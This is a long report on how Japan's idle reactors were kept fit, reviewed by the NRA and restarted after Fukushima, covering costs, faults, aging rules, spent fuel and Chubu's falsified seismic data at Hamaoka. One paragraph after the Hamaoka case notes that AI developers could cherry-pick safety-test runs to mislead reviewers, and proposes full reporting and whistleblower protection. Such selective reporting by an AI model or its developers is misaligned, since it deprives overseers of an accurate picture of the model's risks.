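TEPCO estimates in its business plan that each reactor it restarts at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa will improve its results by about ¥100 billion a year. World Nuclear News reported this figure as the combined gain from units 6 and 7.

The calculation assumes that the reactor replaces market electricity costing about ¥13.5 per kWh. At that price, ¥100 billion buys 7.4 TWh. EIA expects unit 6 to generate 9.5 TWh a year, which would be worth ¥128 billion before the cost of nuclear fuel, so TEPCO's estimate looks conservative.

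Even so, TEPCO does not expect the restarts to solve its problems. It has spent more cash than it earned every year since FY2018. For FY2026, it plans a net profit of ¥256 billion but expects its cash to fall by ¥93 billion because it is investing heavily in the grid and safety work.

Restarting early has not guaranteed profits for other utilities either. In FY2022, when fuel prices soared, eight utilities lost a combined ¥643 billion, according to Asia Business Outlook's *Japan's Kyushu Electric Issues JPY 200 Billion in Preferred Shares*. They included Kyushu and Shikoku, which had restarted reactors years before. The eight did not include Kansai, which had several reactors back in service, or Chubu, which had restarted none.

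Kyushu's loss of ¥56 billion is weak evidence against restarting, because two of its four reactors were off for part of that year. Genkai 3 returned to the grid in December 2022, after Kyushu finished its anti-terrorism facility, and Genkai 4 was off from September to February. The company forecast a profit of ¥90 billion for the following year.

Reactors that restarted also became more expensive to run. Matsukubo calculates that the cost of Kansai's nuclear electricity rose from an average of ¥6.3 per kWh before the accident to ¥13.2 in FY2019, and Kyushu's from ¥6.3 to ¥10.0. These figures include the costs of each company's idle and closed reactors, so they overstate the cost of running a restarted one.

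In 2023, Kyushu bought back the ¥100 billion of preferred shares from its rescue, but it issued ¥200 billion of new ones at the same time. The DBJ, a state bank, took ¥80 billion of them and two private banks took the rest, so Kyushu still had state capital eight years after its first restart.

### Who paid

Shareholders bore much of the cost at first. In FY2012, the utilities' combined loss equaled about half of METI's estimate of the replacement fuel cost. By FY2013, the companies were roughly breaking even, although the estimate had risen to ¥3.6 trillion. Customers were probably paying most of it by then, through higher rates and the companies' cuts to other spending. Customers also paid for upkeep and the fees Japan Atomic Power charged, and later for closed reactors.

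Taxpayers have paid little for the idling itself. The DBJ's ¥150 billion bought shares rather than covering losses, and Kyushu paid dividends on the shares it sold to the bank. The public has far more money at stake in TEPCO, but mostly because of the accident.

The government hopes to sell its TEPCO shares at a gain of ¥4 trillion, which would cover the cost of decontaminating land around Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO would have to be worth about ¥7.5 trillion for that to happen. At a typical share price of 17 times annual profit, it would need to earn around ¥450 billion a year, but it forecasts ¥300 billion for FY2034. The forecast also assumes that the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors restart one after another from February 2026, and TEPCO no longer has a restart date for unit 7.

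## Keeping idle reactors fit to run again

Some of the money the utilities spent on idle reactors went to keeping them able to run. Dan Wells of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) says in EPRI Journal's *The Long Wait* that nuclear plants are "not designed to sit there for 10 years and do nothing." EPRI, a US research body funded mainly by utilities, advised the Japanese companies during the shutdown.

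Most of the machinery came through well. The known faults at restart usually cost days or weeks, after shutdowns that had lasted years.

### What an idle plant still needs

Spent fuel gives off heat for years after a reactor stops, because its radioactive atoms keep decaying. Owners therefore had to keep cooling the pools that held it, and operators stayed in the control rooms.

An idle reactor needs more than cooling. The Atomic Energy Association's *プラント長期停止期間中における保全ガイドライン* (2020), an industry guideline on maintenance during long shutdowns, gives examples of equipment that must stay in service, including emergency diesel generators, seawater systems, ventilation, radiation monitors, compressed air, waste treatment and some cranes. An idle plant therefore takes power from the grid instead of supplying it, and needs its own generators in case the grid fails.

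An idle reactor also needs guards, since it still holds nuclear fuel. Unit 6 at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant passed the NRA's safety screening in 2017, but the NRA then banned TEPCO from running it because of flaws in the plant's anti-terrorism measures, according to Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs* (2026).

NRA rules require special measures when a reactor stops for a considerable period, which the regulator takes to mean about a year or more. The owner must then write a "special maintenance plan". Since April 2020, utilities have submitted these plans to the NRA with their inspection reports. The Atomic Energy Association, known as ATENA, recommends the following steps:

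1. Sort the plant's equipment into what will stay in use and what will stand unused.
2. Work out which unused equipment would deteriorate, and choose a way to preserve it.
3. Schedule inspections for the equipment in use, and for stored equipment that staff run from time to time.
4. Open up or test a sample of the stored equipment, and change the plan if it is deteriorating.
5. Before restart, check whatever the plan left out, then carry out the legally required inspection.

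Utilities have a lot of freedom in how they maintain idle equipment. They may choose not to preserve a piece of equipment and instead repair or replace it before the reactor starts.

The Japan Society of Maintenology's *長期停止中の志賀原子力発電所の設備保全について* (2012) describes an early plan for maintaining the idle reactors at Shika, a two-reactor plant on the Sea of Japan. Each reactor had 30,000 to 35,000 pieces of equipment in its normal maintenance plan. Inspecting them all on the usual schedule would have wasted effort, so staff chose those most likely to deteriorate: cooling systems that were still running, instruments whose readings might drift, equipment that had failed before, and parts that might corrode or clog. They also turned stopped pumps by hand and worked the valves to keep them from sticking.

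Before Fukushima, the Shika plant had already been shut down for about two years between FY2006 and FY2008 because of a turbine inspection, a scandal over an earlier criticality accident and an earthquake. After restarting, it ran for the planned 13 months without major equipment trouble, though unit 2 had to reduce power because of leaking fuel.

The post-Fukushima shutdown was hard to plan for because nobody knew when it would end or what a restart would require. Shika's staff wanted the plant always to be ready for 13 months of operation, but some inspections only made sense shortly before a restart, and there was no date to work back from. Neither of Shika's two reactors has restarted. Data center owners would face the same problem in an AI pause that could be extended every few months, but not in one with a fixed end date.

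### Keeping water in or out

Corrosion needs water and oxygen, so there are two basic ways to preserve pipes and tanks. In wet storage, staff fill the system with treated water. They may add hydrazine, a chemical that removes oxygen, and put nitrogen above the water to keep air out. In dry storage, they drain the system and fill it with dry air or nitrogen. Both methods need regular checks, because hydrazine breaks down, nitrogen leaks out and moisture gets in.

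The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has collected advice on long shutdowns from Armenia, India, Japan and Pakistan in *Ageing Management of Nuclear Power Plants during Delayed Construction Periods, Extended Shutdown* (2021). Recommended practices include:

- blowing dry air through drained systems, for example once a month, and measuring the humidity
- heating idle motors slightly so that damp does not ruin their insulation
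- keeping oil flowing through the turbine's bearings
- before restart, flushing the pipes, testing the motors and checking that the containment building does not leak.

The ATENA and IAEA guidance both appeared about a decade after the accident, when nine reactors had already restarted. Utilities had to work out much of how to maintain idle reactors for themselves, with help from EPRI and each other.

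Mistakes were common enough that ATENA's June 2020 survey of faults during long shutdowns fills several pages. The table lists some of them. ATENA names the plant only in the first two cases.

| Fault | Likely cause | Time idle when found |
|---|---|---|
| Valve stuck in Onagawa 1's boron injection system | Staff had switched off a heater, so boric acid may have crystallized | 1 year 5 months |
| Cracked pipe weld at Ikata 2 | Vibration from an unusual flow of cooling water | 4 years 7 months |
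| Leaking joint in a generator's cooling pipes | Water left behind after draining caused rust | 2 years |
| Acidic water in a reactor vessel | Radiation turned nitrogen in the air into nitric acid during dry storage | 2 years 7 months |
| Seized pump bearing | Dried-out packing and dust | 3 years 11 months |
| Valve motor cut out | Oxide film on an electrical contact | 4 years 6 months |
| Blocked pipe to a water-level gauge | Rust from water left behind after draining | 8 years 8 months |

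Several of the faults came from incomplete draining. A little water trapped with plenty of air can damage a pipe more than keeping it full would. Browns Ferry 1, a US reactor that stood idle from 1985 to 2007, had the same problem in two water systems. The owners of the plants with the leaking generator joint and the acidic water in the reactor vessel both switched to wet storage.

The fault at Ikata 2 is more surprising, because the pipe cracked from use. With the reactor off, staff tested the cooling system by sending all the water around a heat exchanger instead of through it. Doing this for years shook a small pipe until its weld cracked. Only about 10 milliliters of water seeped out, but the crack shows that idling a reactor can put more strain on some of its equipment.

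EPRI reviewed the utilities' start-up plans and found that some plants had struggled to keep their water chemistry right, according to EPRI Journal. Those plants needed recovery plans before they could start safely. Onagawa 2 and Shimane 2, however, returned in 2024 after more than 13 years and reported no significant corrosion. EPRI is partly judging its own advice, but serious corrosion would have been hard to hide once the reactors were running.

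A long shutdown also gave owners time for improvements that would never fit into a normal two-month inspection, but they had to decide whether to invest in a plant that might never run. At Hamaoka, EPRI and Chubu Electric began with about 200 ideas, cut them to 83 that suited the plant, and made a detailed business case for eight. They chose sensors that continuously monitor the motors driving the plant's pumps, and expected these to pay for themselves in under four years. Chubu has since withdrawn its restart application, so it may never get much of that saving.

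### Faults at restart

About ten days after Sendai 1 started up in August 2015, Kyushu Electric found seawater leaking into a condenser, which uses seawater to cool steam from the turbine. The company plugged the damaged tubes, and the reactor entered commercial operation on 10 September. Condenser tubes also leak at plants that run all the time, so the shutdown may have had little to do with the leak. Sendai 2 restarted in October without major trouble.

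Takahama 4 had a worse start in February 2016. Radioactive water leaked inside the plant because someone had failed to tighten a valve bolt. Nine days later, the reactor shut down automatically as Kansai Electric connected the generator to the grid, because the company had set a protective relay too low for the surge of current. Both faults came from human error rather than decay.

Genkai 3 is the clearest case of damage from idleness. It began generating again on 25 March 2018, after more than seven years idle. Five days later, with the reactor at 75% power, staff noticed steam escaping from a pipe on the deaerator, which removes dissolved gases from the non-radioactive water that feeds the steam generators. Kyushu Electric stopped generation at the unit and found a hole in the pipe 13 millimeters long and 6 wide.

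The pipe was outdoors, wrapped in insulation with a metal cover. ATENA reports that rain entered through gaps in the cover and soaked the insulation, and the pipe rusted from the outside. A hot pipe would probably have dried the insulation, but this one had been cold for years. Kyushu's staff walked past the pipe every day and checked it monthly, and again at 5%, 30% and 50% power, but they missed the rust because nobody had ever removed the insulation from the section that failed. Fifteen similar pipes had no obvious corrosion, but the company replaced them all.

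Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 had three separate problems in 2026:

- **A silent alarm.** Before start-up, staff tested a safeguard against withdrawing two control rods at once. An alarm should have sounded, but didn't, because of a wrong setting. Correcting it delayed the start by a day, to 21 January, according to Nuclear Engineering International.
- **An oversensitive alarm.** The alarm that halted the first start-up had detected a slight change in the current in one cable. TEPCO suspected the control rod system and replaced a part, but the problem remained. The current had been within the safe range all along, so TEPCO changed the alarm's setting, Nuclear Engineering International reports.
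- **An electrical fault.** In March, an alarm signaled a minor leak of electricity, which Nuclear News' *Japan's TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026) places in the generator. TEPCO stopped supplying power for eight days.

Together, the problems delayed commercial operation from 26 February to 16 April. The delay of about 50 days was only 1% of the time the reactor had been off.

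Of these faults, only the one at Genkai 3 clearly came from leaving a plant unused. Wrong settings and loose bolts can follow any outage in which people take equipment apart. A long shutdown probably still makes them more likely, because owners modify far more of the plant and have fewer chances to discover mistakes while it is running. The March fault could have come from either disuse or mistakes made during the work.

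The number of faults is harder to interpret. ATENA found only three cases of deterioration during long shutdowns in Japan's national database of nuclear faults, which goes back to 2003, but it searched mainly for reports containing the words "long-term shutdown". A smaller sample from the utilities' own records contained several more. Restarts after years of idleness also got extra attention from the press and the regulator. A stuck valve at Sendai in 2015 would have made national news, but hardly anyone would have heard of it ten years earlier. A fair test would compare these restarts with restarts after an ordinary inspection and allow for the difference in attention.

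Small faults can still be dangerous. ATENA reviewed foreign cases, including one in which a bad contact in a switch caused the wrong group of control rods to move. Nothing comparable has happened in Japan's restarts so far, partly because operators have started the reactors slowly. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, operators withdrew the 205 control rods in batches of 26, and the plant's head, Takeyuki Inagaki, shut the reactor down to investigate an alarm that turned out to be harmless.

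### Operators who had never run a reactor

Experienced staff are harder to replace than pipes. TEPCO had not run a reactor since March 2012, and by 2026 about 60% of the people due to operate Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 had never run one, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A graduate who joined the company in spring 2012 would have been in their mid-thirties before seeing one of its reactors run.

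To make up for this, TEPCO trained crews on the plant's simulator, where they could rehearse operations, including emergencies. It also sent staff to train at other nuclear plants. This complemented the simulator training, since a simulator can reproduce the control room but not the heat, noise and routine of a working plant.

Operators could train elsewhere only because other companies had restarted reactors first, and Japan was fortunate that the companies that waited longest had this option. No reactor in Japan was running when Kyushu Electric was preparing to restart Sendai 1. But that reactor had been off for only about four years, so many of its operators presumably still had experience.

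Not all utilities cut their workforce. Chubu kept its staff at Hamaoka and, according to EPRI Journal, wanted efficiency savings to free people for more important work rather than eliminate jobs. Keeping the staff preserved knowledge of the plant, but it couldn't give new recruits experience of running a reactor.

Without orders for new reactors or routine work on running ones, some suppliers left the nuclear business. Kawasaki Heavy Industries, for example, transferred its nuclear operations to another company in 2021. When a supplier leaves, a utility may be unable to buy identical replacement parts, and any substitutes need new checks.

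When construction of a nuclear plant in one country was delayed for more than 30 years, the builders had to replace about 70% of its structures, systems and components because they were obsolete, according to the IAEA. Japan's reactors have been idle for half as long and had working equipment to begin with, so they should fare better. But the last ones to restart will have the oldest electronics and the least experienced crews.

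### How old is an idle reactor?

After the accident, Japan limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20 years. Time spent shut down counted toward the limit, so an owner could lose 10 of a reactor's 40 years waiting for permission to restart it.

The utilities proposed leaving some of the idle time out of the count, arguing that important equipment hardly deteriorated during a shutdown. In July 2020 the NRA declined to take a side. According to its *高経年化した発電用原子炉に関する安全規制の概要（案）* (2023), the NRA said its job was to set safety standards and check whether each reactor met them, while how long to use nuclear power was a policy decision.

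In 2023, parliament passed a law that, since June 2025, has let METI add certain lost time to the 60-year limit on reactor operation. For example, a reactor that began operating in 1985 and lost ten qualifying years could run until 2055 instead of 2045. Time under a formal order generally does not qualify, so TEPCO will probably not be able to add the period when the NRA banned it from running Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6.

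How well the physics supports this depends on the part:

| Type of aging | What happens while the reactor is off |
|---|---|
| Neutrons making the reactor vessel brittle | Stops |
| Metal fatigue from heating and cooling | Stops, if the equipment is unused |
| Heat damage to cast stainless steel | Stops, because it needs temperatures above about 250°C |
| Stress corrosion cracking | Very slow below 100°C, if the water is clean |
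| Rust | Continues unless staff prevent it |
| Concrete weakening from salt and carbon dioxide | Continues |

The reactor vessel matters most because owners cannot practically replace it. Neutrons do not age it while the reactor is shut down. Concrete is also hard to replace. ATENA calculated its deterioration over 80 years, 60 in operation and 20 idle, and concluded that the remaining margin was sufficient. EPRI had also advised that well-preserved plants should not age while shut down, and that there was a reasonable basis for adding the idle time back to their permitted operating life.

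Both organizations have close ties to the utilities, which benefit from longer lives for their reactors. Even so, the main argument is sound for the vessel. Kyushu Electric's maintenance policy for a reactor's years 40 to 60 adds two measures to its usual work: testing steel samples to see how brittle the vessel has become, and counting the changes in temperature and pressure that cause fatigue. Brittleness and fatigue both depend on how much the reactor has run rather than on its age.

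Obsolescence is a better reason for skepticism. A reactor designed in the 1970s becomes more outdated while it sits idle, and its spare parts become harder to find. The new law addresses this only indirectly. From a reactor's 30th year, the owner needs the NRA to approve a plan for managing aging, and each approval covers at most ten years. The NRA can therefore still stop a reactor from running even if METI has extended its operating life.

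### Running out of room for spent fuel

An idle reactor produces no spent fuel, so the shutdown postponed a storage problem that has returned with the restarts. In December 2025, the pools at 17 Japanese plants held more than 17,000 tons of spent fuel and were nearly 80% full, according to Michigan Public's *Japan reactor restart sparks fresh fears over nuclear waste storage* (2026). That would leave space for roughly 4,500 tons, but the space is unevenly distributed among the plants. The pools at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, are expected to fill within five years.

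Adnkronos' *1,450 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Newly Generated in Japan* (2026) reports that spent fuel storage at Ikata and Onagawa is about 85% full. The 1,450 tons seem to be the spent fuel that reactors have produced since restarting, excluding Shimane 2 and Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6. If so, they make up less than a tenth of all the spent fuel in the pools. Most of the fuel in the pools dates from before the accident.

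Spent fuel is supposed to go to a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of the main island, which would extract uranium and plutonium for reuse. But the recycling program has stalled, and Japan has no permanent disposal site. The government is now considering Minamitorishima, a remote Pacific island, as a possible site, though a full review takes about two decades.

For now, utilities are moving spent fuel around. The pool at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 was 88% full in June 2026, so TEPCO was transferring fuel to the pools of the plant's other reactors, most of which are still idle. TEPCO also hopes to resume shipments to a site in northern Japan that stores fuel in dry casks, which need no pool. Other utilities plan to build dry storage at their own plants. Without a solid plan for the fuel, Inagaki warned, "our power generation will stall sooner or later".

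## Proving the reactors safe under new rules

Even a reactor in good condition could not restart until its owner convinced the NRA that it met the new safety rules. The reviews began in July 2013. Claims Journal's *Japan Formally OKs New Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2013) reported that they would probably take several months, so some plants might reopen by early 2014. The first restart took just over two years, and the median wait for the 15 reactors that have restarted was almost five years.

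### A regulator outside METI

Parliament created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (2012) partly to end METI's double role as promoter and regulator of nuclear power. The new body makes its own decisions, and several rules protect it from METI and the industry:

- The prime minister appoints a chair and four commissioners for five-year terms, with the consent of both houses of parliament. Dismissing one for incapacity or misconduct takes the same consent.
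- Employees and directors of nuclear companies cannot serve as commissioners. The government also excluded anyone who had worked for one in the previous three years, according to Eco-Business' *Rules for selecting members of new nuclear regulatory organization decided*.
- Staff of the Nuclear Regulation Authority may not transfer to government bodies that promote nuclear power, apart from some exceptions in the first five years. Officials who expected to return to METI would have had a reason to please it.

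The NRA has used this independence. After the prime minister called for faster restarts in 2022, its chairman said speeding up the process was unworkable. Utilities had to "prove something extremely difficult", namely that their plants could withstand the forces of nature, according to the World Nuclear Association. Koppenborg (2021), in *Nuclear Restart Politics*, argues that restarts were so slow under a government that wanted them because the "nuclear village", an alliance centered on the ruling party, METI and the industry, had lost its power to put policy into practice.

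### What the new rules require

Under the old rules, utilities decided for themselves how to prepare for a meltdown, and the government had no legal power to apply new standards to existing plants. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Enforcement of the New Regulatory Requirements for Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2013) describes its new rules, which cover severe accidents and apply to every reactor, however old. Applying new rules to existing plants is called backfitting.

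At Fukushima Daiichi, a single tsunami knocked out the generators, batteries, switchboards and seawater pumps. Much of the new rulebook is meant to stop one event from disabling every safety system at once. Each plant must now be able to withstand a tsunami larger than the largest on record. Its seawalls and watertight doors must meet the same earthquake standard as the reactor vessel, because an earthquake could otherwise break them before the wave arrived.

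Owners must also survey the ground beneath the plant in three dimensions, since some underground structures amplify shaking. They use the survey to calculate the strongest shaking the plant should be able to survive, known as the design basis ground motion. They also have to consider tornadoes, forest fires and any volcano within 160 kilometers.

The requirements for backup power rose sharply:

| Power source | Before | Since July 2013 |
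|---|---|---|
| Lines from the grid | Two, not necessarily independent | Two independent lines |
| Generators | Two permanent | Three permanent and two mobile, with fuel for seven days |
| Batteries | One permanent system lasting 30 minutes | Two permanent systems and one mobile, each lasting 24 hours |

Other rules cover the possibility that all of this fails. Owners need portable pumps to get water into an overheating reactor, and ways to keep the containment vessel around it from bursting. One way is a filtered vent, which releases steam while trapping much of the radioactive material. Boiling water reactors needed one before restarting, while pressurized water reactors, which have larger containments, got five more years.

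The rule on active faults is the hardest to satisfy because an owner can't move a reactor off a fault the way it can build a higher seawall. The rule prohibits important safety structures on a fault that could move, since nobody can reliably predict how far the ground would shift. A fault counts as active if the owner cannot rule out movement in the past 120,000 to 130,000 years. If rock layers of that age are missing or unclear, the owner has to examine evidence from as far back as 400,000 years ago.

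The NRA also set an overall regulatory goal that an accident releasing more than 100 terabecquerels of cesium-137, a long-lived radioactive substance, should happen at most once in a million years of operating a reactor. The goal excludes terrorist attacks. If all 33 of Japan's operable reactors ran and just met it, the country could expect one such accident about every 30,000 years.

Most of the rules specify a result and let the utility choose how to achieve it. That suits Japan, where every site has different geology, but it also gave reviewers and utilities plenty to argue about at each plant.

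### From application to restart

The NRA normally reviews an owner's documents one after another. To save time, it let owners submit all of them together in 2013 and reviewed them in parallel. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *The flow of review and inspection for checking conformity* (2015) describes the stages:

1. **Basic design.** The owner applies to change the reactor's license and submits its estimates of earthquakes and other hazards, along with its main defenses against them. The NRA also judges whether the company is technically competent.
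2. **Construction plan.** The owner submits the detailed design and its methods of quality control. Both must match the basic design.
3. **Operating rules.** The owner explains how staff will run and maintain the plant, and what they will do in an accident.
4. **Inspections.** NRA inspectors check that the new equipment matches the plan and meets technical standards. Except for testing, the owner can't use it until it passes.

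The NRA approves a draft report on the basic design and makes its final decision two or three months later. Further inspections follow startup, and commercial operation begins once the reactor passes them.

Most of the long disputes were about the basic design. If the NRA rejects an owner's estimate of the strongest earthquake, the owner has to recalculate it and may have to strengthen pipes, supports and buildings. Reviewing the documents in parallel could not help much, because the owner can't finish the detailed design until that estimate is settled.

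### How long it took

The table uses World Nuclear Association dates. Some mark start-up and others commercial operation, but using start-up dates throughout would hardly change the overall median. The medians in a row don't add up because the median reactor differs from column to column.

| Reactors | Months from application to basic design permission | Months from permission to restart | Total months |
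|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all 15 | 24 | 17 | 59 |
| Median of 12 pressurized water reactors | 19 | 15 | 57.5 |
| Median of 3 boiling water reactors | 74 | 56 | 132 |
| Sendai 1, the fastest | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Takahama 1 | 13 | 88 | 101 |
| Shimane 2 | 93 | 39 | 132 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the slowest | 51 | 100 | 151 |

On average, the 15 reactors waited 35 months for permission and another 38 months to restart. The first period included time the owners spent redoing their calculations, so the regulator was not responsible for all of it. The second period covered construction, inspections, the remaining paperwork and getting local consent.

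Just over half of the 15 reactors restarted within ten months after their construction plans were approved, which suggests that their owners had done much of the building work during the review. Takahama 1 got its basic design permission faster than almost any other reactor but then took more than seven years to restart, largely because it was old and needed a lot of work. At Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the NRA's ban on TEPCO lasted until December 2023, and the prefectural assembly did not clear the way for a restart until two years later.

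The median of 59 months makes the process look faster than it was, because it leaves out reactors that never completed it. Owners applied to restart 25 existing reactors. Twelve restarted within 102 months, and the thirteenth, Onagawa 2, took 130. The other 12 took longer, are still waiting or have dropped out, so the median for all 25 is 130 months, or almost 11 years. The Renewable Energy Institute estimates an average of nearly 14 years for all applicants, but this includes forecasts for reactors that have not restarted.

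### Why the reviews took so long

Part of the problem was that applications queued up at the NRA, a new organization that still had to recruit specialists. Owners applied for 12 reactors in July 2013 and for four more by the end of the year. In March 2014, the NRA decided to prioritize Sendai 1 and 2, according to JAIF, and they received permission that September.

The queue doesn't explain the longest waits, however. Hokkaido Electric applied to restart Tomari 3 in the same month as Kyushu applied to restart Sendai, but got permission almost 11 years later. The owner of Takahama 1 and 2 applied in 2015 and waited only 13 months. Those reactors share a site with units 3 and 4, so the NRA had probably already settled most of the questions about earthquakes. The owner also needed approval for a longer operating life before a legal deadline, which put pressure on both sides to finish.

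Preparing for natural hazards caused much of the delay. JAIF reported that the last stage of Shimane 2's basic design review was mainly about tsunami defenses. At Tomari, Hokkaido Electric finished a seawall up to 6.5 meters high in 2014, on ground 10 meters above the sea. It is now building a new 19-meter wall and expects to finish it around March 2027.

Tomari 3 had been in commercial operation for two years and four months when it stopped in 2012. The NRA approved its basic design on 30 July 2025, after a review that lasted five times as long as the reactor had operated. Hokkaido's governor agreed to the restart that December, according to JAIF, but the reactor can't restart until the wall is finished.

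The rules also kept changing. The Nuclear Regulation Authority admitted in 2013 that it had written them under "strict time constraints" and would have to keep revising them. In April 2021, for example, it introduced a standard response spectrum, a common minimum estimate of the shaking from earthquakes on unknown faults. Reviewers then had to consider whether plants' designs needed to account for stronger shaking.

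Boiling water reactors had an additional problem because the utilities' agreements with local governments required the prefecture to approve the filtered vents, which would release some radioactivity if used in an emergency. Only three boiling water reactors have restarted, though, so it is hard to separate the effect of the design from the problems of particular sites and owners.

### New demands on approved reactors

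Even after passing the review, each reactor needs a backup facility in case terrorists attack it, for example by crashing an aircraft into it. The facility has its own control room, power supply and pumps, and is located away from the reactor building, for example 100 meters away.

The NRA originally wanted these facilities by July 2018. It later gave each owner five years from the approval of the reactor's main construction plan, according to JAIF. Utilities still fell behind, and in April 2019 the NRA announced it would not extend the deadlines, a decision that affected at least ten reactors.

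The NRA approved Mihama 3's plan in October 2016, but the reactor did not restart until June 2021. It ran for four months, shut down when it missed its deadline, and stayed off until September 2022. Ohi 3 also had to shut down, from August 2022 to January 2023. Missing the deadline did not make these reactors more dangerous, but the NRA had already relaxed the rule once, and the utilities would have learned from another extension that its deadlines were negotiable.

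New science could also reopen a review. In May 2019, the NRA ordered Kansai Electric to backfit seven reactors that had already passed review under the new rules, because of a new analysis of a possible eruption of Mount Daisen, a dormant volcano.

### The refusal of Tsuruga 2

The NRA has refused only one reactor so far, Tsuruga 2. In November 2015, Japan Atomic Power applied to restart it, and the review came to depend on whether a fault under the plant was active.

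In FY2020, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) confirmed that the company had rewritten data in its records of boreholes, the holes drilled to sample the rock under a site. The NRA rated this level III on a four-level scale, with level I the most serious. It let the review resume in October 2022, after inspecting how the company prepared its documents.

In July 2024, the NRA concluded that an active fault ran under the plant, and on 13 November it formally refused permission, according to METI (2026). The decision took nine years. Hokuriku Electric may face the same problem at Shika 1, where the NRA said in 2016 that a fault could be active, although the company disputes this.

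### Falsified earthquake data at Hamaoka

Chubu Electric's deception at Hamaoka was more serious because it concerned the strength of the earthquake the plant had to withstand. Estimates of future shaking depend on assumptions about how the fault will break, so engineers run the calculation many times under different conditions. Chubu told the NRA that it produced 20 sets of seismic waves and used the one closest to the average as its "representative wave".

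In fact, employees chose the wave they wanted first, then picked 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). This let them present unusually weak shaking as typical. An outside committee of lawyers examined 225 suspect assessments and found misconduct in at least 208. The other 17 had too few records to judge, Xinhua reported in December.

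The committee found that the falsification began by about 2012, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). Staff felt pressure from senior managers because the restart was behind schedule. Senior management dismissed concerns that whistleblowers raised in 2019 and 2021. Chubu did not apply until 2014, so slow reviews can't have started the fraud, though they may have added to the pressure later.

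The NRA did not notice the fraud. In 2023, it considered Chubu's estimate of the shaking "generally appropriate", and it began asking questions only after an outside source contacted it in February 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Hamaoka safety review suspended*. Chubu confirmed the fraud to the NRA that December and made it public in January 2026.

The NRA suspended the review on 14 January. It also began checking other utilities for similar misconduct, according to the antinuclear group WISE International (2026). In July, NRA staff reported that Chubu had continued the fraud after their investigation began (Jiji Press, *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe*, 2026). NRA chairman Shinsuke Yamanaka said he suspected a cover-up and "malicious intent", Nuclear Engineering International reported.

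Chubu withdrew its applications in September. In November, it announced disciplinary action against seven former executives, according to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026). On 1 December, Japanese media reported that NRA staff had put the case in the most serious of their four categories. The NRA is expected to penalize the company by the end of the year.

Safety reviews of AI models could have the same weakness. A developer could test a model many times under different conditions and submit only the results it liked, and a reviewer would have trouble noticing that others were missing. Requiring developers to submit the results of every test run would help, as would protecting employees who report omissions.

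### Upgrade costs and closures

Utilities greatly underestimated the cost of the upgrades. In April 2012, before the new rules existed, Kansai planned to spend a little over ¥200 billion on earthquake and tsunami defenses for 11 reactors, or about ¥18 billion each. The World Nuclear Association puts the cost of restarting a reactor at $700 million to $1 billion, or roughly ¥80 billion to ¥110 billion at 2017 exchange rates. This estimate includes more than earthquake and tsunami defenses, so the two figures are not fully comparable.

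The most recent industry total, from a JAIF survey, is an estimated ¥1.9 trillion spent by eight companies from FY2011 to March 2017. Eleven of the 15 reactors had yet to return to service by then, so the total today must be much higher. Some of that money will probably never earn anything, such as the ¥400 billion Chubu spent on a 22-meter sea wall at Hamaoka, where no reactor has restarted. In January 2026, JAIF asked the government to let a planned public loan program for new reactors cover safety work at existing ones too.

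The cost of upgrading a reactor depends little on its size, so upgrades were hardest to justify for small, old reactors. Shikoku Electric closed Ikata 1 in 2016 rather than spend an estimated ¥170 billion upgrading a 39-year-old reactor with a capacity of about 0.54 GW. Ikata 2 and Onagawa 1 followed in 2018.

Of the 21 reactors that owners have closed since the accident, ten were at TEPCO's two plants in Fukushima. The other 11 include the five that utilities gave up in March 2015, when METI changed the accounting rules. The new safety rules therefore helped close about as many reactors as the disaster did, though some of the 11 were near the end of their operating lives anyway.

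### Needless delay or overdue scrutiny?

People who consider the delay needless can cite the NRA's decisions and the cost of waiting. The NRA has made final decisions on the basic design of 19 existing reactors and approved 18. From FY2011 to FY2016, the utilities spent ¥1.9 trillion on safety work, while METI estimated that replacement fuel cost ¥15.5 trillion. Even if METI's estimate is double the true figure, the fuel cost about four times as much as the safety work.

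The reviews may have been useful despite the high approval rate, because owners won approval after adding generators, pumps, vents and higher walls, many of which they might never have added voluntarily. *Japan's Nuclear Safety Governance after Fukushima*, a policy brief from APLN, describes the failure of regulation as one of the main causes of the accident and the regulator's independence as the most important reform. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Florentine Koppenborg book discussion at the University of Vienna*, Koppenborg argues in a later book that the NRA resisted capture by the industry and that its independence raised the cost of nuclear power.

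The Hamaoka case supports both sides to some extent. It shows that at least one large utility could not be trusted with its own safety case, even after Fukushima. It also shows that nine years of review, from 2014 to 2023, failed to uncover a fraud that employees already knew about.

The scrutiny was overdue, but Japan did not have to keep nearly every reactor off until it was complete. The NRA let Ohi 3 and 4 run until September 2013, and it gave all owners extra years to build some of the backup equipment. It could also have let the reactors at the safest sites run with portable generators and pumps while it examined the rest of their applications. That would have saved a lot of fuel but risked an accident at a plant whose review was unfinished.

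## Governors, courts and voters in the restart decisions

A reactor that had passed the NRA's review could still stay off for years. Most restarts depended more on governors than on the courts, although only the courts had a clear legal power to block them.

| Who | What they could do | Source of their power |
|---|---|---|
| Host governor and mayor | Withhold consent to a restart | Agreements with the utility, and custom |
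| Local assemblies | Support or undermine the governor or mayor | Control of local budgets and ordinances |
| Neighboring towns and prefectures | Usually only comment | Weaker agreements |
| Residents, including those of other prefectures | Ask a court to stop the reactor | The right to protect their lives and health |
| Voters | Replace any of the politicians | Elections |

The national government could ask for a restart and offer money, but it could not order a governor to agree.

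### Consent without a law

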